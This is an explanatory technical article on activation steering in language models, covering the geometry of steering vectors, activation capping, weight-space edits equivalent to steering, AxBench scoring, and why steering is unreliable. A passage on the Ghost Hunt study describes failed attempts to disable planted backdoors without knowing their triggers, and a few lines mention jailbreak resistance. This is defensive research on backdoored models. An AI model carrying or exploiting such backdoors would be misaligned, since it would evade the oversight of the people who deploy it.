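### How a push reaches the text

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 24 of 32. Their steering vector v was the mean difference across 256 pairs of texts, scaled to length one. During generation, each token passes through the first 24 layers as usual. The program then adds αv to its activation, and layers 25 to 32 process the sum. The program samples a token from the resulting probabilities and uses it as the next input.

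Researchers differ on which tokens to steer. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token during generation. Turner and colleagues added their "Love" minus "Hate" vector only at the first few tokens of the prompt, and attention carried its effect to later tokens.

The vector stays in the residual stream after layer 24, but the later layers also respond to it. If F(h) is what layer 25 adds to an activation h, the push changes the activation after that layer by

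αv + F(h + αv) − F(h)

At low strengths, the part that comes from F is roughly proportional to α, so doubling α roughly doubles the whole change. At higher strengths this can fail, because layers contain neurons that do almost nothing until their input passes a threshold, and a large push can switch on neurons that a small one doesn't.

Normalisation also makes a push along v weaken everything else in the activation, because each layer in Llama and Qwen models divides the activation by its overall size before working on it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to v. Adding 10v makes its length 14.1, so after the division the original content has 71 per cent of its usual size. Adding 30v leaves it with 32 per cent, so the later layers still receive the information about the subject and grammar of the sentence, but much more weakly.

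The effect also builds up over tokens. From layer 25 on, each token can attend to the steered activations of earlier tokens. This alone does not make the push grow without limit, because attention takes a weighted average, and the average of fifty similar pushes is about as large as one. The generated text has a more lasting influence. If a push makes the model begin a review with "Sadly", all 32 layers then process that word, and even an unsteered model would probably continue in the same tone.

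Small changes in probability therefore matter over a long answer. If steering raises the chance of an insult from 1 to 3 per cent per token, the chance of at least one insult in 50 tokens rises from 39 to 78 per cent. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not in real text, where one insult may well make another more likely.

### Too weak, useful and too strong

As the steering strength rises from zero, the output usually does not change at first. At higher strengths, more of the concept appears and the text remains readable. If the strength rises too far, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense.

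A choice between two words illustrates the first part of this curve. Suppose a model prefers "good" to "bad" by 3 units of log-odds, and each unit of steering strength α shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards "bad". The chance of "bad" is 5 per cent without steering, 27 per cent at α = 4, 50 per cent at α = 6 and 88 per cent at α = 10. If the program always picks the most likely word, the output doesn't change until α passes 6. Doubling α from 10 to 20 can add at most 12 percentage points to the chance of "bad", but it doubles the disturbance to the activation. Repetition at high strengths probably has a similar cause, since the same vector dominates every activation and leaves the later layers less information to distinguish one position in the text from the next.

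A push can be too weak to have any effect. When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn horses into motorcycles in generated text, strength 1 left the text unchanged and strength 3 worked. Sometimes no strength works. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. No single push worked across a whole family of models without breaking some of them. A direction computed from general questions about backdoors did no better than random directions. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not know the trigger.

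A steering strength that produces the desired concept may still reduce the model's general performance. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 review by researchers who had worked on the method, reports that steering vectors often reduced performance substantially and that many studies either did not measure this effect or underestimated it.

### Strength and the size of activations

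The effect of a steering strength α depends on the lengths of both the activation and the steering vector v. If v has length one and is perpendicular to an activation of length 10, adding 8v turns the activation by 39 degrees. If the activation has length 100, adding 8v turns it by less than 5 degrees. Some researchers scale v to length one, while others leave the mean difference as it is. Doubling v and halving α gives the same intervention.

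The same α can also have different effects within a single model. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the length of activations varies between texts. In Llama and Qwen models, the lengths were fairly similar in the middle and later layers, except at the first token of a prompt. In Gemma, they varied far more in most layers, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where that model applies normalisation. A fixed α therefore rotates some tokens' activations much further than others.

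### Angle and length

Aparin and Gaintseva propose replacing α with two numbers. The first is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector:

c = (v·h) / r

where r is the length of h and v has length one. The second is the length itself. Adding αv changes both. To change them separately, write h = r(cv + √(1 − c²)q), where q is the direction of everything in h that is perpendicular to v. An activation with a chosen cosine γ and a length β times the original is then

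h′ = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)q)

Steering an activation to a cosine of 0.7 with v, an angle of 46 degrees, is a strong intervention, because two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The table shows three ways to reach 0.7 from an activation of length 10 that starts perpendicular to v.

| Edit | Amount along v | Everything else | Length |
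|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Add 9.8v | 9.8 | 10 | 14.0 |
| Turn, keeping the length (β = 1) | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Turn and lengthen by a fifth (β = 1.2) | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |

All three edited activations point in the same direction. Some recent methods use the one that keeps the original length, on the theory that an activation's direction represents concepts and a normal length protects the quality of the text.

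Aparin and Gaintseva confirmed the first half of this theory for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations scaled to length one were about as accurate as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance. Their results did not support the second half. At high values of γ, keeping the original length often sharply raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Adding a vector to reach the same angle raised it less. With γ fixed at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed concept scores by no more than about 2.5 points. They tried no β above 1.2, so the best length may be greater.

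They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. But in models that normalise each layer's input, layer 25 receives the same input whatever the edited activation's length, because normalising removes the length and keeps only the direction. Length must therefore have its effect afterwards, when layer 25 adds its output to the stream, since the same output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. A longer activation may be more stable because later layers, which are responding to an unusual input, have less influence on it.

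Another of their comparisons fits neither explanation well. When they added the same αv to every token's activation and then restored each activation's original length, the output was about as good as when they left the lengths alone. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserved length, but gave much higher perplexity at high strengths. So how a method distributes the change across tokens also matters. These results come from one layer per model and one way of computing the steering vector, and they don't give a rule for choosing β in a new model.

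To reach the same angle on every token by addition, the strength has to change from token to token:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

If a token's activation already points towards the concept, the program gives it only a small push, or pushes it away from the concept if its cosine with the concept direction is above γ. So the program has to measure the concept in each activation before it can steer.

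### Capping

Constant steering pushes every token, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, push only when a measurement falls below a threshold. Their axis is a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant character from other identities it can take on. If v is that direction with length one and τ is the threshold, their rule, activation capping, is

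h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h)v

The threshold τ sets a minimum score for each token. With τ = 4, a token that scores 6 stays at 6, and tokens that score 1 and −2 both move to 4. Adding 3v to every token would instead give scores of 9, 4 and 1, which raises the first token unnecessarily and leaves the last one below the threshold.

Lu and colleagues set τ from the scores of 912,000 responses that their models wrote as the assistant or as other characters. They chose the 25th percentile because it gave the best balance between safety and ability. This value is also close to the average score of the assistant's own responses, so capping alters some ordinary assistant text, but only by raising its score towards a typical value. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. In Qwen3-32B, the best range was layers 46 to 53.

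A threshold depends on the texts used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured where a model's default character lies on the English axis when the model works in other languages, and found that thresholds set on English do not transfer. If a language's normal score lies below the English floor, capping pushes the model constantly, but if the score lies far above the floor, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

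### One vector to detect and another to steer

Capping uses the same vector to measure an activation and to change it. A widely discussed experiment from November 2026 turned out to use one vector for measuring and another for changing. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often gets stuck repeating a few lines of its reasoning, better at mathematics. Astra could edit the model's weights but not train it. After Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

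Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming neural networks. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. It moves the model's activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on their current values.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The mean difference between them, scaled to length one, gave a direction v in which the residual stream moves when the model loops. Astra then edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Each MLP computes 3,584 hidden numbers, which form a vector m, and uses them as weights in a sum of fixed vectors:

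m₁k₁ + m₂k₂ + m₃k₃ + …

The MLP adds this sum to the residual stream. Astra replaced some of the fixed vectors kⱼ with

kⱼ − α(v·kⱼ)v

At α = 1, this removes the part of kⱼ that pushes the model towards looping. At α = 6, which Astra finally chose, a push of 1 towards looping becomes a push of 5 away from it. Over the whole sum, the edit adds

(w·m)v

to the residual stream, where wⱼ = −α(v·kⱼ) for each vector that Astra edited and wⱼ = 0 for the others. This is the formula h′ = h + (w·h + b)v with b = 0, except that w reads the MLP's hidden numbers instead of the residual stream.

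Wang and colleagues use the term "sensing vector" for the vector that determines the size of the push. Here we detect with w and steer with v, which cannot be the same vector because w has 3,584 numbers and v has 1,024.

In Astra's own trials, accuracy on practice problems depended on the strength of the edit, α. Editing every kⱼ in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 per cent to 33 per cent at α = 1, 43 per cent at α = 2 and 48 per cent at α = 3. A random direction gave 12.5 per cent. Restricting the edit to the 64 vectors per layer that pushed most towards looping, and raising α to 6, gave 55 per cent. Astra used a fresh batch of problems for each trial, so differences of a few points may be noise.

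Because w and v do different things, researchers can improve them separately. Barry kept Astra's v and chose w with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. He labelled tokens as looping or productive and sought a w that would give a large push away from looping on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. Such a w must separate the two kinds of token, as a detector does, but its output sets the size of the push. The new w changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 for Astra's edit in the same test. Wang and colleagues also kept v but trained w, which improved on Astra's result too.

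The score also depended on the text used to compute v. It fell from 51.7 to 47.8 per cent when Barry used the model's own looping and productive text instead of Astra's short examples. Wang and colleagues likewise found the synthetic examples substantially more effective than real output.

Steering with a push that depends linearly on the activation predates this work. In 2024, *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tested it on a small classification problem. The linear push did better than a fixed vector when the required change was complex, but it needed more data when the task was easy.

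### One vector, four tasks

Capping and sensing vectors adjust the size of a push but still rely on the assumption that the direction has one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two common forms of that assumption, taken from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept, or more confidence that it is present. The second, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together.

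In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single vector v₁ and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding α₁v₁ steers a language model for one task, α₂v₁ for a second, and so on. Each strength steers only for its own task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steer well for a different task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

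Hewitt obtained these vectors by gradient descent, not by averaging activations. Gradient descent starts from some vector and repeatedly adjusts its numbers to make the desired responses more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities too much.

A few neurons are enough to show how such results are possible. Let s be the distance an activation has moved along v₁, and let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The combination

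ReLU(s − 1) − 2ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 0 up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, and is 0 again from s = 3 on. A network with this combination would respond to a push of 2 and ignore pushes of 1 and 4. Four such combinations, centred on different distances, could start four different tasks. Similarly, if a and b are the distances along two vectors, ReLU(a + b − 1.5) is 0 when either is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1. If its output also suppressed the two original tasks, adding both vectors would produce only the third. Real models contain many thousands of neurons with similar thresholds, though Hewitt's vectors need not work in exactly this way.

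These experiments give reason to doubt that a vector's strength only controls how much of one concept appears in the output. If a vector produces negative sentiment at one strength, doubling the strength may not produce more of it, and a strength between two tested values may not behave like either. A name such as "the sentiment vector" is justified only for the strengths at which someone has checked the output. Similarly, a developer who adds a politeness vector to a brevity vector has to test the sum as a new intervention.

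One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because he optimised them and a model might never use such directions itself. He replies that there is no good reason to think mean differences or autoencoder features are more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and with fewer unwanted effects. He also invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples.

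Hewitt's reply answers the charge that the vectors are irrelevant to practice. He found vectors whose task changes with strength by searching for them, which proves that they exist but leaves open how often a vector computed for one concept has a second effect at another strength. He accepts that additive steering works well and that some directions may be truly linear, but he argues against relying on linearity where safety depends on it.

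### Where adding a vector works

There is plenty of evidence that a fixed vector can steer a model usefully. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues computed vectors as the difference in activations between prompts with and without an instruction. Adding these vectors made models better at following instructions about format, length and which words to include.

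In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients in the small Qwen model. The changes were concentrated on internal numbers that hardly vary from token to token. A sensing vector that reads a constant gives the same push at every token, so an edit confined to those numbers amounts to plain steering. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

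Syed also combined this kind of edit with Astra's. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent, Syed's scored 46.7 per cent at half strength, and the two together scored 62.2 per cent. Syed's edits scored slightly lower at full strength than at half strength, at 45.6 to 45.7 per cent.

How well steering works depends partly on the examples used to build the vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activations of positive and negative examples are well separated and the activation differences between paired examples point in similar directions.

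A vector can also steer without matching the model's own representation of a concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a vector represented its concept, the feature for that concept should have been prominent. For every steering method and layer, it was among the top 20 features in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. Some of these failures may come from the autoencoder, since its features can be mislabelled or can divide concepts differently from the way people do.

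## Measuring whether steering worked

Researchers can score a flip by counting how often the model gives the predicted answer. Steering has no single predicted answer, because many different texts could show more of a concept. Someone has to read each response and judge how much of the concept it contains, whether it still answers the user and whether it reads well. Testing one method at one layer with 500 concepts, ten instructions and 14 strengths produces 70,000 responses, so researchers usually have a language model judge them.

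### Three ratings and one score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that many later comparisons use. AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". The model answers ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards one of these concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

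- concept (C): how well the response works the concept in
- instruction (I): how closely the response relates to what the user asked
- fluency (F): how natural the text is

The judge rates each quality in a separate prompt and writes a short explanation before the score. When Wu and colleagues tried a single combined prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the question.

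The score for a response is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 would give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1.0, while their ordinary average is 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. This happens when an otherwise perfect answer leaves out the concept, or when a response lists concept words without addressing the question.

Since the judge gives only whole numbers, a response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 1.0 could mean that every response was mediocre or that half were perfect and half failed, which would be very different for a user.

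In one of the paper's examples, the concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction is to explain natural selection. A prompted model compared natural selection to an artist revealing a sculpture's beauty. It scored 1 for concept and 2 on each of the other measures, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered with an autoencoder feature described natural selection as "a resounding success" and credited the enthusiasm of everyone involved.

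### Different rankings for detection and steering

AxBench tests detection and steering on the same concepts, using two layers from each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, each method scores texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and texts without it. The table shows averages over the four layers as of January 2025.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
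|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Main direction of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
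| Main direction of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were best at detection, with no statistically significant difference between them. Prompting was best at steering, followed by the fine-tuning methods. Among the methods that add a vector, only ReFT-r1 came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single vector for both tasks at once, so that the vector detects the concept and, when added, makes example responses more probable.

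The probe nearly tied for first on detection but came second to last on steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature by its detection accuracy raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, so relying on detection results alone would have led to the wrong choice of feature for steering.

Some of the gap may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings of the probe, ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector by detection accuracy but tuned the fine-tuning methods for steering. In the detection half, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to activations, reached an AUC of 0.914, so the generated texts evidently contain words that give away the concept. A method could therefore do well on this test by picking up on vocabulary alone.

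### Why prompting is the baseline to beat

A developer who wants more of a concept in a model's output will usually try prompting first. Prompting needs no access to activations, so it works on models whose weights are secret. If a short prompt produces more of the concept than a steering vector and causes less damage, the vector has no practical advantage for that task.

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes a fairly elaborate prompt for each concept, telling the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this with prompts averaging 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the original 1.075. Prompting works much better on a more capable model. Its average score in AxBench rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the average for steering with the mean difference stayed at 0.24. Both models date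 from 2024, and newer ones probably follow prompts even better, so steering may compare less well on them.

Comparing steering with a careless prompt makes steering look better than it is. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts written for each concept with a fixed template. On Gemma-2-2B, the tailored prompts raised the concept rating by 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the template, and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11, compared with 0.30.

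Steering can still be useful where prompting scores higher. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, which a prompt doesn't allow. A fixed vector takes up no context and adds almost no running time. Steering may also be harder for a user to override. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) cites results from Zou and colleagues in which steering withstood attacks that broke safeguards based on prompts and fine-tuning.

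Steering and prompting can also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte report in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that adding steering to a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, though some models became less coherent. Researchers can also use a steering vector to test a claim about a model's activations, and the result can be informative even if a prompt would have produced more of the concept.

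### A flow in place of a fixed vector

By May 2026 a steering method had overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a small network, FLAS, that takes in the current activation and a description of the concept in words, and computes which way to move the activation. It moves the activation part of the way, computes a new direction from the new position, and repeats:

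hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here c is the description, v is the network's output, N is the number of steps, tₖ = kT/N is the time at step k, and T controls the strength. If v were the same vector at every step, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering. In FLAS, the direction can change between steps and between tokens.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts to make responses containing each concept more probable. Because the network takes a description of the concept as input, it can steer towards concepts it wasn't trained on. The table gives scores on these held-out concepts. HyperSteer, an earlier method, also generates its vector from a description.

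| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

FLAS used three steps and the same T for every concept, whereas in AxBench most steering methods can use the strength that works best for each concept. With only one step, FLAS's score on the smaller model fell to 0.837. The total movements of different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, so no single vector could reproduce what the network does.

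FLAS's lead over prompting is large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on the 9B model. The 95 per cent interval around FLAS's 2B score extends about 0.046 either way, so a lead of 0.022 could be chance. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers but drew their own held-out concepts, because AxBench's list is not public, so the two methods were probably tested on different concepts. Rerunning the prompts on the new concepts would settle whether this affected the comparison. FLAS makes text generation about 1.5 times slower on the 2B model and 1.4 times slower on the 9B model.

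### What the score leaves out

AxBench's judge is instructed to ignore whether a response is informative, and none of its ratings measures whether the response is true. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the concept was numerical references and the question was why city dwellers can't see the stars. FLAS scored 1.2 for a response with a claim about 181,000 artificial lights and a garbled one about $1,200 of environmental damage. The answer produced by prompting explained light pollution sensibly but contained no numbers, and it scored 0.

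Yang and colleagues therefore measured far more side effects. They compared 23 methods, including FLAS and prompting, using the judge's ratings and tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They scaled eleven measures of damage to a comparable range, averaged them, and plotted the average against the concept rating. On either Gemma-2 model, no steering method achieved a higher concept rating than prompting without doing more damage.

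The next table shows part of the reason. It gives the change in the judge's ratings between unsteered and steered Gemma-2-2B for 50 concepts, at the steering strength with the best overall score. A-PSR is the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. "Other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

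| Method | Concept, English | Instruction, English | Fluency, English | Concept, other languages | Instruction, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.03 | −0.20 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.34 | −0.58 |
| FLAS | +1.06 | −0.67 | −0.15 | +0.47 | −0.57 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.68 | −0.32 | −0.21 | +0.67 | −0.56 |
| Mean difference | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.31 | −0.61 |

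A-PSR and FLAS put more of the concept into the English text than prompting did, but their answers were much less relevant to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise found that their method beat prompting on AxBench's score by expressing the concept more strongly, but its answers were noticeably less relevant on the 2B model.

This comparison may be unfair to FLAS. Yang and colleagues trained the methods on 500 concepts, but in Jin and colleagues' experiments, FLAS overtook prompting on new concepts only when the training set grew to somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The ranking also depends on weighting all eleven kinds of damage equally. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular tests, so a developer who cares only about mathematics, for example, might rank the methods differently.

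Another way to expose the trade-off is to set a minimum for the instruction and fluency ratings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tried this on 50 AxBench concepts. With a minimum of 1.0, no method lost more than a tenth of its gain over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses rose sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest effects. At 1.5, two methods seemed to improve, but only because the minimum had excluded concepts they handled badly. Anyone comparing methods this way therefore has to report how many concepts remain.

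### An agent scored on both tasks

Few methods since AxBench have reported both detection and steering. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, July 2026) reports both for HARP, a method that needs no training. HARP gives a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its surrounding text, and tools for averaging and subtracting them. To find the direction for a named concept, the agent writes 25 example sentences that differ as little as possible except in the concept, then takes a mean difference.

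On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, HARP detected the concept with an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.704 for the matching autoencoder feature. When the negative examples were all on related topics, the AUCs were 0.856 and 0.693. HARP's steering score was 0.20, compared with 0.02 for the autoencoder.

Despite the tenfold advantage, both scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 2, and the autoencoder scored above zero on only one concept. The steering test did not include prompting or an ordinary mean difference computed from AxBench's examples. When Balasubramanian and Feizi picked the strength that maximised the concept rating for each concept, HARP's average rating reached 0.78, so the direction does affect the text. However, fluency and relevance collapsed at strengths of 200 and above.

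The scores can't be compared with those in AxBench's table either, because Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of GPT-5 mini. They reported 0.140 for autoencoder features at the same layer, seven times as high.

### Inputs that respond the wrong way

An average can also hide inputs on which steering backfires. If a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 2 on 60 per cent of questions and lowers them by 1 on the other 40 per cent, the average change is still +0.8.

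Tan and colleagues tested how steering affects individual questions in 40 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, sycophancy and other behaviours. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat with mean-difference vectors at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the model's preference, in log-odds, for the answer that shows the behaviour at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour lowers the model's preference for that answer. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, even though the vector worked on average.

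Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. In some datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, in others when it was labelled B, and many vectors worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples. Much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

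In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues found that steering lowered the preference for the desired answer on about a third of all questions, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. They tried seven ways of prompting the model to collect activations, and none clearly helped. The properties that make steering work better on average, agreement between the paired differences and separation of the two groups, also go with fewer questions that move the wrong way. Braun and colleagues measured agreement with the steering vector d as

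agreement = average of cos(d, h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well.

Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that the main cause of unreliable steering is inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent length. Steering more strongly is therefore unlikely to help, and could move the inputs that already respond badly further the wrong way.

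These results came from one 2023 model, but Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same pattern in six newer ones from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |d|² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the mean difference, d. Its denominator is the sum of the variances of all the activation's numbers within each group, added across both groups. If d has length 5 and the variances sum to 10 in each group, the ratio is 25/20 = 1.25. Across 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial activations with a known concept direction, the ratio was higher when the mean difference recovered that direction more accurately.

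A developer can compute the ratio before generating any text, so it is a quick way to rule out vectors that are unlikely to work. But it predicts how well a vector works on a dataset as a whole, and does not identify the individual inputs that will respond badly. All these studies measured choices between two fixed answers, so a high ratio does not guarantee fluent text. A separate problem is that some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect even on average.

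### Checking the judge

People and judge models agree well about whether a concept is present. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), people's concept ratings for 432 steered texts correlated with the judge's at 0.87. Agreement was closest for narrowly defined concepts.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on 1,200 texts, using the same scale of 0 to 2. They agreed adequately on concept and fluency but less on instruction-following. In 176 cases, the human raters gave a 1 for a weak relation to the instruction, while the judge gave a 2. If concept and fluency both scored 2, that error would raise AxBench's score from 1.5 to 2. It would favour methods whose answers stray from the question, which is the main side effect of strong steering.

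A second judge model from another company can show whether a ranking depends on which model does the judging. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges mostly agreed about which methods improved on simple steering, but gave the same verdict on only 59.2 per cent of individual comparisons. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much. With three phrasings of the same question, one judge preferred the first of two methods in 20, 24 and 33 cases out of 50, so the phrasing could change which method won. A small lead therefore needs support from several phrasings, a second judge and a sample of ratings by people who don't know which method produced each text.

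### Other checks

Steering needs a random-direction control for the same reason as flipping. Yang and colleagues build theirs by shuffling the training labels before computing the mean difference. The control goes through the same steps as the real vector but has no connection to the concept. If outputs steered with it also get high concept ratings, either the judge's ratings are too high or the concept is so common that it appears anyway. A shuffled mean difference is usually much shorter than the real one, so researchers have to scale it up to the same length.

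Comparing steering methods requires results at many strengths, because two methods can look equal at one setting and very different at another. Strength values mean different things for different methods, so a fair comparison plots damage against the amount of the concept and compares the damage where methods achieve the same amount. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction rating for every vector method.

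A study that reports a single strength should choose it on one set of instructions and test it on another, as Wu and colleagues did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines, selects the best of 20 strengths for each feature, while prompting has no strength to select. In Jin and colleagues' data, scores for the same concept typically vary by about 0.43 between instructions. If 20 strengths were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best average over 20 instructions would be about 0.18 too high by luck alone, an advantage that testing on new instructions would remove.

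General ability tests can detect damage that a judge can't see in fluent text. For example, a steered model may write well about wooden tables but be worse at arithmetic than before. The tests should use the steering strength the developer plans to use, and should cover safety behaviour, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Tests of unrelated concepts show whether the vector affects more than its target. A politeness vector might also make a model agree with false statements, which tests of fluency and perhaps mathematics would miss. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains, so they probably came from other concepts mixed into the vector rather than from simply disturbing the model.

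Finally, the test prompts should differ from the training examples as much as users' prompts will. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods and found that, when they switched from English to other languages, most still added about as much of the concept, but 11 lost more relevance than in English and 9 lost more fluency. Rating only the concept would have missed most of this damage.

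## Why a good detector can fail to steer, or steer backwards

In AxBench, the linear probe was one of the best detectors but the second-worst steering method. Marks and Tegmark's truth probe also classified statements well but changed the model's verdicts much less than the mean difference did. A small example shows how a vector can detect a concept perfectly and still push the model the wrong way.

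### A two-number example

Suppose that an activation has two numbers,

h = (z + 10n, n)

where z is the amount of the concept and n is something unrelated that also varies between texts, such as how formal they are. The detection direction w = (1, −10) gives

w·h = (z + 10n) − 10n = z

so it reads the concept exactly, whatever the value of n. A trained probe would find this direction too, because the formula for logistic regression, Σ⁻¹d, gives a multiple of (1, −10) if n varies independently of z.

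When the concept increases by 1 and nothing else changes, the activation moves by a = (1, 0). The angle between a and w is about 84 degrees, because most of w cancels n.

Suppose a later component of the model responds to r·h, where r = (1, 0.2). More of the concept strengthens the response, since r·a = 1. Adding w weakens it, since r·w = 1 − 2 = −1, even though the detector's score rises by w·w = 101. For the table's AUC column, z is 1 in texts with the concept and −1 in texts without it, and n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

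| Vector | AUC as a detector | Change in w·h when added | Change in the component's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, −10) | 1.00 | +101 | −1 |
| a = (1, 0) | 0.56 | +1 | +1 |

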